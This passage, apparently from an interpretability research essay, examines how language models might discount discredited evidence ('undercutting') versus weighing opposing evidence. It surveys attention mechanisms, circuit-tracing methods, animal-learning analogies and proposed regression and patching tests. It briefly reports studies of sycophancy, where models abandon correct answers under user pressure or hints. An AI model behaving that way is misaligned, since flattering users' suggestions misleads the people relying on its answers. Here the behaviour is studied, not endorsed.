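The gate gives the right answer in every row. The fixed vector is wrong when there are no statements and when there are three, the conditional vector is wrong only when there are three, and the override does not use the camera evidence. If every training example contained one guessed statement and no other evidence, all four mechanisms would fit the examples equally well.

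If an opposing vector always matched the total strength of the guessed statements, it would give the same answers as the gate unless something disturbed only one of the two pushes.

Positions compete for a head's attention, so a fall in attention to a statement doesn't by itself show that the statement was undercut. Suppose a second, honest witness says "not black", and her statement gets the same attention score as the first. Each statement then gets a weight of 9/19, or 0.47. The first statement's contribution has nearly halved, though nothing has discredited it. To identify an undercut, a researcher would have to check that the statement's own score fell, and that other contrary evidence doesn't also lower it.

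This competition also means that a single head averages the witnesses' testimony instead of adding it up. With three honest witnesses for "black" and one against, the head in the example would give "black" a probability of 0.77, when the right answer is 0.988. The model would need other heads or layers to account for the number of witnesses.

### Interactions outside attention

The other main part of a transformer layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the simplest version, the nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron could then compute max(0, c − g), where c is 1 if the file contains the witness's statement. It would behave like the blocking node in the earlier network. Many recent models also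 multiply two signals inside the MLP, which allows the kind of gating that attention performs.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the connections in trained models' circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Combining evidence from independent witnesses takes only something like an ADDER gate, whereas undercutting takes an AND gate with one input reversed, so that a witness's statement counts only if the witness wasn't guessing. In the circuits the paper examined, AND gates often joined paths with different necessary functions, and OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

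Normalisation alone could also produce an interaction in a model's answers. Before each layer, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a roughly constant length. Suppose the vector at the last position has a component of 3 towards "black" and a component of 4 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the component towards "black" 0.6. If the note adds a vector of length 12 at right angles to both, the total length becomes 13 and the rescaled component towards "black" falls to 0.23, even though the note added nothing that opposes it. Evidence from the camera would shrink in the same proportion, so the note would have lowered confidence generally rather than undercut the witness.

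### What frozen attention hides

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a way to draw the path from a prompt to a model's answer. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In the resulting attribution graph, the nodes are mostly active features, and the edges show how much each one adds to another. To make these effects add up, the team froze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values they had on that prompt.

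An analysis that freezes attention doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. Their graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the answer "B" back to features on and just after the letter B in the list of options, but it omits the important step of how the model picked out 1945.

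The same omission could hide an undercutter. If the note about guessing stops the last position from attending to the witness's statement, the edge from the statement to "black" will be weak or missing, and nothing in the graph will connect this to the note. The graph could look the same if the model had never treated the statement as relevant. But an opposing vector would appear as a negative edge or path from the note to "black". These graphs therefore reveal outweighing better than undercutting, and anyone who relied on them would tend to underestimate how often undercutting happens.

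Ameisen and colleagues describe a second gap, which affects gating in MLPs. The graphs include only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that another one has suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and things switch off "can't answer" features. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Similarly, a feature that carried the witness's support to "black" unless she was guessing would be missing from the graph for the guessing file. A researcher could find it by comparing that file with one in which she had a clear view.

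*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also holds attention weights constant and calls explaining them a separate, harder problem.

### Explaining where a head looks

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic published a way to fill in the missing step. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used the fact that the residual stream is approximately a sum of features. A head's score is then a sum over pairs of features, one at the position doing the reading and one at the position it might read:

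score(q, s) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i(q) × a_j(s) × (f_i W_QK f_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i(q) is how active feature i is at position q, f_i is the feature's direction, and W_QK combines W_Q and W_K. The formula omits the division by √d. Each term is a QK attribution, which raises the head's attention score for a position if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, which links where a head attended to what it did with the information. In the World War II example, they found heads that attend to features marking a correct answer.

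In another case studied by Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They had expected the model to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of that. In both prompts, important features came from the word "banana", but different heads read them. When yellow is at the reading position and banana is at the position being read, the scores of some heads, called concordance heads, rise, and the scores of others, called discordance heads, fall. Red and banana lower the scores of concordance heads and raise those of discordance heads.

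They then suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one in the "yellow" prompt, but only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". This shows that a signal at one position can control how much a head attends to another, which a defeater would need to do to act through attention. The example isn't undercutting, though, because a red banana conflicts with what the model has learned about bananas.

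QK attributions explain a head's attention scores, but the attention weight on a position also depends on the scores at other positions. To explain why a head did not attend to the witness's statement, a researcher has to look for negative terms there and positive terms elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects, so they inspected them by hand. An undercutter that works through attention is an inhibitory effect, so a researcher would have to suspect it before finding it.

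Other heads can also compensate. In an experiment on repeated names, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the heads, but on fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a later head starts attending to it. If so, a statement that one head has stopped attending to might still affect the answer through another.

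Several methods from 2026 address parts of this problem. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) measure how signals from earlier components affect a head's attention weight, which takes competition between positions into account. They start from a position that the head attends to and remove the most important signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. This explains why a head attended to a position, but the procedure can't start from a position the head ignored. For the witness, one would have to run it on the file without the note, then check which of those signals changed when the note was added. Many of the signals are also hard to put into words. An automated test found that 63% were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

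*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for researchers who already have a hypothesis. The researcher collects queries and keys that match on a chosen feature, and others that don't match but are otherwise alike. The difference between the two groups' average products of queries and keys shows the directions in which the head represents that feature. The researcher can then calculate how much of a score the chosen features explain. In the witness example, a query and key could count as matching when the person the note discredits is the one who made the statement.

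Searching for unknown causes would be easier if attention involved fewer pairs of positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to attend more sparsely. About one-sixteenth as many pairs then accounted for 90% of the attribution.

### Heads that suppress other heads' reading

Trained models contain attention heads that stop other heads from copying certain information. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Alice". In 2023, Wang and colleagues used patching to identify the heads responsible. Some heads copy names to the output. Others, called S-Inhibition heads, change the queries of these name-copying heads so that they don't copy the repeated name, Bob.

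Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, recovered this arrangement without patching. They traced credit for an answer backwards, dividing it at each head among the inputs to the query, the key and the value. S-Inhibition heads appeared among the inputs to the name-copying heads' queries in every trace, with a median rank of first, but among the inputs to their keys in only 48% of traces, with a median rank of tenth. The method measures contributions rather than causal effects, but these results agree with the earlier patching results. An undercutter could use the same mechanism after a statement has already appeared in the file, though its function here is different because the repetition of Bob's name doesn't discredit any evidence.

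In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found another kind of suppression in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested one attention head on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's query-key circuit causes this. A country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, but after the head's matrices are applied, the similarity between the country's query and those cities' keys is −0.47. For foreign cities' keys, it is close to zero.

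So a head can learn to avoid exactly the positions that stand in some relation to the position it attends from. For an undercutter, that relation would be "this note discredits that statement". Luger and colleagues caution that they have explained only part of what this head does. Another head links the two halves of a year, and attributions for single examples did not show that its strong attention stopped after 1986. Likewise, finding a negative term in one witness file would not establish a general rule for discredited witnesses.

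### When a model doesn't recognise a name

A case closer to gating involves facts that a model recalls from training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two sizes of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they searched the model's activations for directions that separated the two groups. One direction was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

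These directions affect what the model retrieves. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact about a player, early attention heads combine the parts of the name at its last token, and later heads move the relevant fact from there to the end of the prompt. The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction at the last token of a known name, these heads attended less to the name, and adding the "known" direction had the opposite effect. The directions probably act on the heads' keys, since the change was at the position these heads attend to. The effect was weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion-parameter one.

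Intervening on the direction also changes whether the model answers. In the chat version of the smaller model, adding the direction raised refusals to nearly 100% on a set of questions about unknown entities, and could make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Preventing every component from writing in that direction made refusals much rarer.

This signal resembles undercutting because it doesn't support any particular alternative fact, such as a different birthplace, and it reduces how much later heads read. The closest match is the experiment on known names, where the model had stored information to retrieve and the heads retrieved less of it. With a name the model doesn't know, there may be no stored fact to cancel.

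But the signal lowers attention to the whole name, whereas an undercutter, such as news about one witness, should remove one piece of support and leave the others. The signal also depends on whether the model recognises the name, not on a note in the prompt about the quality of some evidence. And a refusal might come from a late override as well as from the drop in attention. The experiments show that the direction affects both attention and refusals, but not how much the change in attention contributes to the refusals.

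The size of the intervention is another complication. In the refusal experiments, Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. If that vector were at right angles to the existing stream, normalisation would shrink the stream's original contents to about 45% of their previous size. The researchers compared their directions with random ones, using vectors of the same length in the attention experiments, and concluded that the directions themselves regulate attention.

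### Evidence that enters but does not accumulate

Neuroscientists have studied a similar problem in animals and in recurrent networks, which process inputs over time and feed each state into the next. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two monkeys a cloud of moving, coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. On many trials the motion favoured one target and the colour favoured the other.

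The monkeys largely ignored whichever kind of evidence was irrelevant. Recordings showed that this evidence still arrived unfiltered in the prefrontal cortex, the area where the evidence builds up into a choice. Many researchers had expected the brain to filter it out earlier.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the same task. Its activity behaved in much the same way, and its output was completely unaffected by the irrelevant input. The state of the network moved along an approximate line, and its position on the line recorded the evidence so far. Near the line, its behaviour is roughly

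dx/dt = M x + I

where x is the distance from a resting point on the line, I is the incoming evidence, and M describes how the network's units affect one another. A push along the line lasts, and pushes in all other directions fade. How far a brief input finally moves the state along the line depends on I · s, where s is called the selection vector. When colour is relevant, s is at right angles to the motion evidence, so motion disturbs the network for a moment and leaves no lasting trace on the choice.

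In transformer terms, this evidence is fetched but scaled down to zero. No opposing signal is needed, and the motion doesn't affect the choice, however strong it is. That makes it a better model of undercutting than of outweighing. The analogy is imperfect because the cue makes motion irrelevant to the question but doesn't discredit it as a guide to the direction of the dots.

Timing also matters because the cue was visible while the evidence arrived, whereas the information that a statement was a guess may come after the statement. Once the network has moved along the line, its position records only the total. Like the man who forgot where his belief came from, the network can't trace that total back to the separate inputs unless it has stored them elsewhere.

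There are two ways to make I · s smaller in one context than in another, and Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the Selection Mechanisms in Context-Dependent Computation through Low-Rank Neural Network Modeling*, separate them with an identity:

Δ(I · s) = ΔI · s̄ + Ī · Δs

Δ is the difference between the two contexts, and a bar marks the average over them. The first term, input modulation, comes from a change in how the network represents the evidence. The second, selection vector modulation, comes from a change in what the network picks up. For example, if s is (1, 0) in both contexts and the evidence is (1, 1) when relevant and (0, 1) when not, the product falls from 1 to 0 through input modulation alone. The evidence can still be read perfectly from the second coordinate. If the evidence instead stays at (1, 0) while s turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the product falls from 1 to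 0 through selection vector modulation alone.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard analysis of average neural activity can't tell the two cases apart, because the irrelevant evidence stays readable in both. They also found that networks with the simplest possible connections, in which all feedback passes through a single direction, can solve the task only by input modulation, and that changing the selection vector requires more complex connections.

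The recordings from monkeys don't settle which mechanism the brain uses. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted two models to them, one in which context changes the network's internal dynamics and one in which it subtly changes the inputs. Both models performed equally well. Rats may select the relevant input at an earlier stage of processing than monkeys do. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* found that the rats' auditory cortex encoded both relevant and irrelevant sounds, but only the relevant ones also appeared along a separate "selection axis". The prefrontal cortex encoded only the decision.

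## Tests that tell cancellation from opposition

Neuroscientists studying how a monkey's brain ignores evidence are limited to the recordings they have, but researchers can rerun a language model on as many versions of a file as they like, changing one sentence at a time, and can overwrite the model's internal states. This lets them choose cases in which cancelling a cue and opposing it lead to different results.

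### Reversing the cue

The simplest way to tell cancellation from opposition is to reverse what the witness says. If she says "black", the news that she was guessing and a second witness who says "not black" both leave the listener at even odds. If she says "not black", the news that she was guessing still brings the listener back to even odds, but the second witness now agrees with her and makes a black car less likely. This applies De Benedetto and Peruzzi's test for undercutters, which is whether the evidence would weaken a report no matter what the report said.

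The test needs four versions of the file. Let x be +1 if the witness says "black" and −1 if she says "not black", and let D be 1 if the file contains the defeater and 0 if it doesn't. The model's log-odds for "black" are then

log-odds = b0 + b1x + b2D + b3xD

Here b0 is the model's leaning apart from the evidence, and b1 is the force of the witness's statement. The defeater shifts the answer by b2 regardless of what she said, and changes the force of her statement by b3. Four coefficients can always fit four numbers exactly, so a researcher would repeat the test with many stories and look for a consistent pattern.

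The table gives the log-odds for a witness with a likelihood ratio of 9, starting from even odds. In the last row, the accident happened in an unlit taxi depot where most of the cars are white. The witness couldn't have seen the colour, and the location itself is evidence against "black", with an assumed likelihood ratio of 1/3.

| Defeater | She says "black" | She says "not black" | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
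| None | 2.20 | −2.20 | – | – |
| She was guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.20 |
| Second witness says "not black" | 0 | −4.39 | −2.20 | 0 |
| She guesses half the time | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | −1.35 |
| Unlit depot, mostly white cars | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −2.20 |

A complete undercutter removes the slope, so b3 = −b1 and b2 = 0. A pure rebutter lowers the level, so b2 is negative and b3 = 0.

Reversing the cue catches a mistake that comparing "black" with silence would miss. Suppose a model has a counterweight against "black" that activates whenever the file contains both a statement and news that she guessed. The model gives the right answer whether she says "black" or nothing. But if she guesses "not black", her statement and the counterweight both count against "black", and the log-odds fall to −4.39.

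Files in which the witness says nothing are still worth including, because b2 alone can mislead. Suppose the news is that she guesses half the time and always guesses "black". Her "black" then raises the log-odds by only 0.55, but her "not black" still lowers them by 2.20, since she never says it when guessing. The regression gives −0.83 for both b2 and b3, as if the news were partly a rebutter. It isn't, because the same news leaves the log-odds at 0 when she says nothing.

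This design is derived from Bayes' rule and is not an established method, but some published experiments come close to it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes one in which models were asked whether a story's narrator had acted wrongly. The conversation contained a planted earlier verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and the user then added either a line of pressure or a neutral line. The analysis compared log-odds. The experiment crosses the direction of the verdict with a second factor, but that factor is social pressure, not a reason to distrust the verdict.

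*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) comes closer to varying b3, since it describes tests of how models respond to a hint as the stated accuracy of its source changes. For a question with four options and a source that is right with probability r, the hint should shift the log-odds of the suggested option by ln[3r / (1 − r)] under Bayes' rule. The shift is zero when r is 25%, the accuracy of a random guess.

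The closest experiment with people is in Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), *Argument Content and Argument Source*. They gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues in which one speaker tried to convince another of a claim, such as that a drug was safe. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and had read about them in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10. The strength of the evidence and the reliability of the source both affected the ratings, and they interacted, with strong evidence from a reliable source rated especially high. But the evidence always supported the claim, so the experiment can't show whether an unreliable source also moves belief back up when the evidence is against the claim. It also measured ratings, not log-odds, which matters for reasons given below.

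### The same regression inside the model

The regression also works on a model's internal state. Suppose the question is whether the car was black. The model scores "yes" and "no" by comparing its final vector with a fixed vector for each word. The difference between the two fixed vectors is a direction in the residual stream, and the model's leaning is how far its state at the last position lies along that direction. A researcher can measure the leaning after every layer and fit b0 to b3 each time.

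The mechanisms described earlier would leave different traces. In the files where she was guessing, the slope that remains is b1 + b3. If attention no longer fetches her statement, this slope stays near zero at every layer. If the model fetches the statement and then adds a counterweight that matches it in either direction, the slope rises in the middle layers and falls back to zero later. These two mechanisms can give the same answers in every file, in which case the internal regression can distinguish them but the outputs can't. A fixed push towards "no" doesn't change the slope, but makes b2 negative from the layer where the push arrives. With a late override, the slope remains through the last layer while the score for "can't tell" rises, so the researcher has to record that score too.

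Readings from the middle layers are not yet log-odds, because later layers will rescale them, so the ratio of b3 to b1 is more informative than either number alone. A slope of zero in an early layer may only mean that the model still represents the statement's support in another direction or at another position.

### Strengthening the cue

In ASPIC+, an argument's strength can protect it from a rebuttal but not from an undercut. In the regression, this translates to a prediction about the slope that remains when the defeater is present. The table shows that slope for two witnesses, who are right 90% and 99.9% of the time when they are looking. Without a defeater, the slopes would be 2.20 and 6.91.

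| What happens to her statement | Right 90% of the time | Right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A second witness contradicts it | 2.20 | 6.91 |
| She was certainly guessing | 0 | 0 |
| She guesses half the time | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| The model halves its force | 1.10 | 3.45 |

The last two rows distinguish a model that reasons correctly about partial reliability from one that only reduces the cue's weight. When a witness guesses half the time, the correct slope levels off at 1.10 as her eyesight improves. If the model instead halves the weight of her testimony, the slope keeps growing.

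*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives a general formula for this ceiling. Somebody draws a coloured chip from one of two urns, and a reporter announces its colour, truthfully with probability q. If p is the share of red chips in one urn and of the other colour in the other, the log-likelihood ratio of the report is

ln { [(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)] / [p − q(2p − 1)] }

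If a reporter is truthful 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2.8 when p is 0.9 and 3.9 when p is 0.99. It can never exceed q / (1 − q), which is 4 here. Hahn and colleagues plot the same levelling off for a source with a 60% chance of being reliable, using evidence with likelihood ratios from 2.25 to about ten trillion.

A researcher would want to test cues of several strengths to see whether the slope stays flat, levels off or keeps rising. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) created such cues in *Many Biases, One Circuit* by varying how strongly a user's message suggested an answer to a multiple-choice question.

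### Defeating the defeater

Suppose the police find that the note about guessing refers to somebody else. The witness's statement should then regain its force, so the log-odds go from 0 to 2.20 if she said "black" and from 0 to −2.20 if she said "not black". Now suppose instead that the defeater was the second witness, and he turns out to have been guessing. Discarding his statement raises the log-odds by 2.20 in both files, from 0 to 2.20 and from −4.39 to −2.20. The final log-odds are the same in both cases, but removing the undercutter restores the slope, meaning how much the log-odds depend on the first witness's statement, while removing the rebutter restores the level and leaves the slope unchanged.

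The test also exposes models that get the first step right for the wrong reason. A model might have learned to add 2.20 in favour of "black" whenever it reads a correction. That works if the witness said "black", but if she said "not black", the model's answer becomes the colour that a reliable witness ruled out. A model might also respond to the word "guessing" itself. A correction such as "she was not the one who was guessing" repeats the word, so the model could move further from her statement when it should move back towards it.

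A third possibility is that nothing returns. The model may have dropped the statement's support before it reached the correction, or it may be using a summary that omits the statement. Failure to reinstate the conclusion is therefore not evidence that the original defeater was a rebutter.

### Moving the defeater to another cue

In the earlier camera example, news that a witness was guessing affects only her own statement, while a witness who says "not black" counts against all the evidence for "black". Presenting the defeater with only the camera footage should therefore help to tell cancellation from opposition.

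Psychologists who study animal learning have used the same test for decades. *Occasion Setting* (Fraser and Holland, 2019) reviews experiments on how one signal can change an animal's response to another. Suppose a rat gets food after a tone, except when a light accompanies the tone. The rat could learn that the light means no food, which makes the light a conditioned inhibitor that opposes the outcome. Or it could learn that the light means the tone will not be followed by food, which makes the light a negative occasion setter that modulates the link between tone and food. Timing strongly influences which the rat learns. In Holland's experiments, a light that came on together with the tone usually became an inhibitor, and one that came on earlier usually became an occasion setter.

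Either way, the rat stops responding to the tone when it has seen the light. Three further tests tell the two apart.

| Test | Conditioned inhibitor | Negative occasion setter |
|---|---|---|
| Present the light with a different, separately trained signal for food | Reduces the response | Has little or no effect |
| Pair the light itself with food, then present it with the tone | No longer suppresses the response to the tone | Still suppresses it |
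| Measure how quickly the rat learns that the light predicts food | Slower than for a new signal | Not slowed |

Cole, Barnet and Miller (1997) ran two of these tests in *An Evaluation of Conditioned Inhibition as Defined by Rescorla's Two-Test Strategy*. Their rats learned that a flashing light meant a shock unless a "safe" sound came with it, and that a different, "dangerous" sound always meant a shock. Frightened rats take longer to resume drinking. The rats resumed drinking sooner when they heard the dangerous and safe sounds together than when they heard the dangerous sound alone or with a neutral one. In a second experiment, the rats were also slow to learn to fear the safe sound when it was paired with shock.

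Both tests are needed because attention could explain either result alone. An animal might respond less to a sound that signals danger because an added sound distracts it, and it might learn slowly about the added sound because it ignores that sound. But it can't easily be paying extra attention to the added sound and ignoring it. Distraction is a worry with language models too, since an attention head divides its attention among positions. A vivid note about guessing could draw attention away from the witness's statement just because it is vivid. The comparison file should therefore contain an equally vivid note that has no bearing on her reliability.

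The second test in the table also has a counterpart for language models. Suppose police records show that witnesses guess three times as often when the car is black, because black cars are hard to see at night. Learning that this witness was guessing now adds 1.10 to the log-odds of "black", but her statement still adds nothing. The log-odds should be 1.10 whichever colour she named, which gives a b2 of 1.10 and a b3 of −2.20. Rats can do something similar. In one experiment that Fraser and Holland describe, two signals each predicted food by themselves, and each meant that a third signal would not be followed by food. The rats responded more to the two signals together than to either alone, and the pair also suppressed the response to the third signal more.

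The results in animals are more mixed than the table suggests. In Holland's laboratory, occasion setters affected signals that had been the targets of other occasion setters, but not signals trained separately. Another laboratory has consistently found less of this transfer. A language model should show a similar mixture. What it knows about guessing should apply to any new witness described in a note as guessing, but a note about one witness shouldn't affect the camera. The second cue in the test should be one that the note couldn't be about.

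Some results fit neither category. Balea, Nelson and colleagues (2020) report four experiments in *Extinction Contexts Fail to Transfer Control*. People learned, for example, that a food caused illness in one restaurant, and later that it no longer did in another. The experiments tested whether the second restaurant would act as an occasion setter or as an inhibitor for other foods, and found neither pattern.

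Even a clear result does not establish the mechanism. The animal may have learned to treat "light then tone" as a single signal, different from the tone alone, and theories of this kind explain many of the same findings. Fraser and Holland warn that passing two or three tests does not guarantee that one signal is modulating another. They also describe a neural network, by the psychologist Nestor Schmajuk and colleagues, that reproduces most of the behaviour in their review. The tone excites the network's output directly, while the light excites hidden units that inhibit the output. The network therefore behaves as if the light modulated the tone's link with food, but the inhibition from the light is actually counteracting the excitation from the tone, much as in the counterweight network.

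### Patching the defeater's state into another file

Activation patching applies the same idea to the model's internal state. The researcher runs the model on the file with the note about guessing, copies the activations at the note's tokens, and pastes them into the same positions in a file with a neutral note. Patching into a file with a "black" statement can't distinguish cancelling from opposing, as explained earlier, but patching into other files can.

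| Evidence in the recipient file | Before patching | If the state cancels her statement | If the state pushes towards "not black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says "black" | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| She says "not black" | −2.20 | 0 | −4.39 |
| She says nothing | 0 | 0 | −2.20 |
| Camera footage shows a black car | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |

It matters which positions the researcher copies from. By the later layers, the last position may already hold the answer, in which case pasting its state would carry "undecided" into every recipient, including the one with camera footage. The note's positions are safer, but they come after the witness's statement and can attend to it, so a state copied from a file in which she said "black" might bring some of that statement along. Repeating the test with states from files in which she said "not black" would show whether it does.

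The choice of comparison patches is another source of error. Gupta and colleagues studied cues such as "I think the answer is B", which make models abandon correct answers. A final round of training had made one model more responsive to such cues. To find out why, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after that round. This moved each version's response most of the way to the other's. But some random sets of layers had about as large an effect. These sets included a layer containing an attention head that strongly influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues then tested 20 new random sets that avoided this layer and the other layers of interest, and all had much smaller effects.

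A patch that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. The defeater's information may be spread over positions that the researcher didn't copy, or the model may recompute it from the text each time.

### Adding later evidence

Evidence that a reasoner has discarded and evidence that it has balanced can also differ in what happens next. Suppose someone wants to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and at first regards every rate as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1) / (n + 2). The person sees 20 heads in a row, and then one of two things happens:

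- They learn that the 20 heads came from a faulty recording and say nothing about the coin. No tosses remain, and the probability of heads is 1/2.
- They see 20 tails. The coin has now landed heads in 20 of 40 tosses, and the probability is 21/42, also 1/2.

The coin then lands heads four more times. If the first 20 heads were discarded, the probability of heads on the next flip rises to 5/6, or 0.83. If 20 tails balanced them, it rises only to 25/46, or 0.54. Both cases gave the same prediction before these four flips, so the size of the change shows whether that prediction rested on no evidence or on a lot.

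This test works on a language model only if the model's beliefs reflect the weight of the evidence behind them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Future* that they often don't. The researchers gave nine open models (8 billion to 397 billion parameters) information about a coin in several forms. Two of these, a list of every toss in order and a summary giving only the number of heads and tails, should be equivalent. The researchers then added the same new tosses to each form and measured how far the model's prediction moved.

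To measure weight, they fitted the prediction after the new tosses as

prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ is the share in the m new tosses. The weight of the old evidence is m × a / S, which is the number of new tosses it is worth. For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64.

Across the nine models, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 tosses when given as a record, and between 9 and 151 when given as a summary. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest ones. The wording of the question also changed the value. In the largest model, a summary of 64 tosses was worth 9 when the question asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when it asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

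In a more direct comparison, the researchers selected records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In the fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. In the sixth, it moved equally far after both.

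Li and colleagues suggest that the models do not keep a count of their evidence and instead recover its weight each time by rereading the text. Attempts to transfer weight between records fit this view. In two models, copying the activations at the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record did not give the short record more weight. Adding a steering vector, which is a direction in activation space, could make two of the smaller models answer as if they had seen a different record. But 16 new tosses removed most of this effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place.

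None of their experiments involved discredited tosses, but the results limit what a model's response to later tosses can show about whether it discarded earlier ones. Suppose a model treats 40 balanced tosses as if they were worth 4. Four new heads would then raise its probability of heads to 0.70 instead of 0.54. If it gave the 40 tosses no weight, the probability would rise to 0.83, the same as if it had discarded them. A model whose probability rises to 0.83 after it learns of a faulty recording may therefore have correctly discarded the 20 heads, or it may fail to track how much evidence it has.

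Two extra files can show whether the test suits a given model. One contains no old tosses, and the other contains 20 heads and 20 tails that nobody has discredited. If four new heads have the same effect in both, the test is useless for that model. If the effects differ, the researcher can see which is closer to the effect in the discredited file. All the files should present tosses in the same form, because a model can respond differently to a record and a summary.

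Written reasoning reduces the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the counts and added the new tosses, and 64 old tosses had a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Two proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave both forms a weight near 64, although Claude's reasoning could not be switched off. But when a model answers from a count it has written down, the test may show only that the model left the faulty recording out of that count, not how the earlier tosses affected its internal state.

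The test doesn't work for a yes-or-no claim with independent evidence, such as whether the car was black. The log-odds are 0 whether the first witness was guessing or a second one contradicted her, and an honest third witness who says "black" adds 2.20 in both cases. An ideal reasoner needs only the current probability to respond to new independent evidence about such a claim. A coin's rate of heads is different because it can take many values, and a reasoner can be more or less sure of it while making the same prediction about the next toss. For the car, later evidence separates the two cases only if it bears on the earlier sources, for example by showing that the second witness was guessing.

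### What can imitate either result

An ordinary rebutter can look like an undercutter on the probability scale. If the defeater is a second witness who says "not black", fitting the regression to probabilities gives a b1 of 0.40 and a b3 of −0.16, as if the second witness had removed about two-fifths of the first one's influence.

In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan use simulated data to show that changing the scale can reverse an interaction. In their example, a mentoring programme reduces the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The effect is larger on site when measured in percentage points, but larger for remote workers when measured in log-odds.

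*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that if the lines on a graph of the results cross, no rescaling that keeps the values in the same order can remove the interaction. This is another reason to reverse the cue. Learning that the witness was guessing lowers the log-odds if she said "black" and raises them if she said "not black", and this would hold on any such scale. Hahn and colleagues included no evidence against the claim, so rescaling might remove their interaction.

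Ceilings cause a similar problem, even in log-odds. Suppose a researcher estimates a model's probability by sampling 100 answers. If three honest witnesses say "black", the model should answer "black" 99.9% of the time, and a contrary witness should lower this to 98.8%. That is a fall of 2.20 in log-odds, but the counts would hardly change, so the researcher might conclude that the contrary witness had no effect. Or suppose a model's log-odds always stay between −3 and 3. When both witnesses say "not black", the result is then −3 instead of −4.39, and the regression gives a b3 of −0.70 for a pure rebutter. It is safer to read the probabilities directly from the model and to use cues weak enough to keep its log-odds away from their limits.

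A contrary witness makes the first witness's statement more surprising, which is a reason to trust her less, as in the experiments by Collins and colleagues. For an ideal reasoner, b3 is still zero if the witnesses are independent, because the ratio of 9 already allows for the chance that the first witness is unreliable. A rebutter is therefore not always partly an undercutter. But a model that discounts the first witness's statement a second time because someone contradicted it would show a negative b3.

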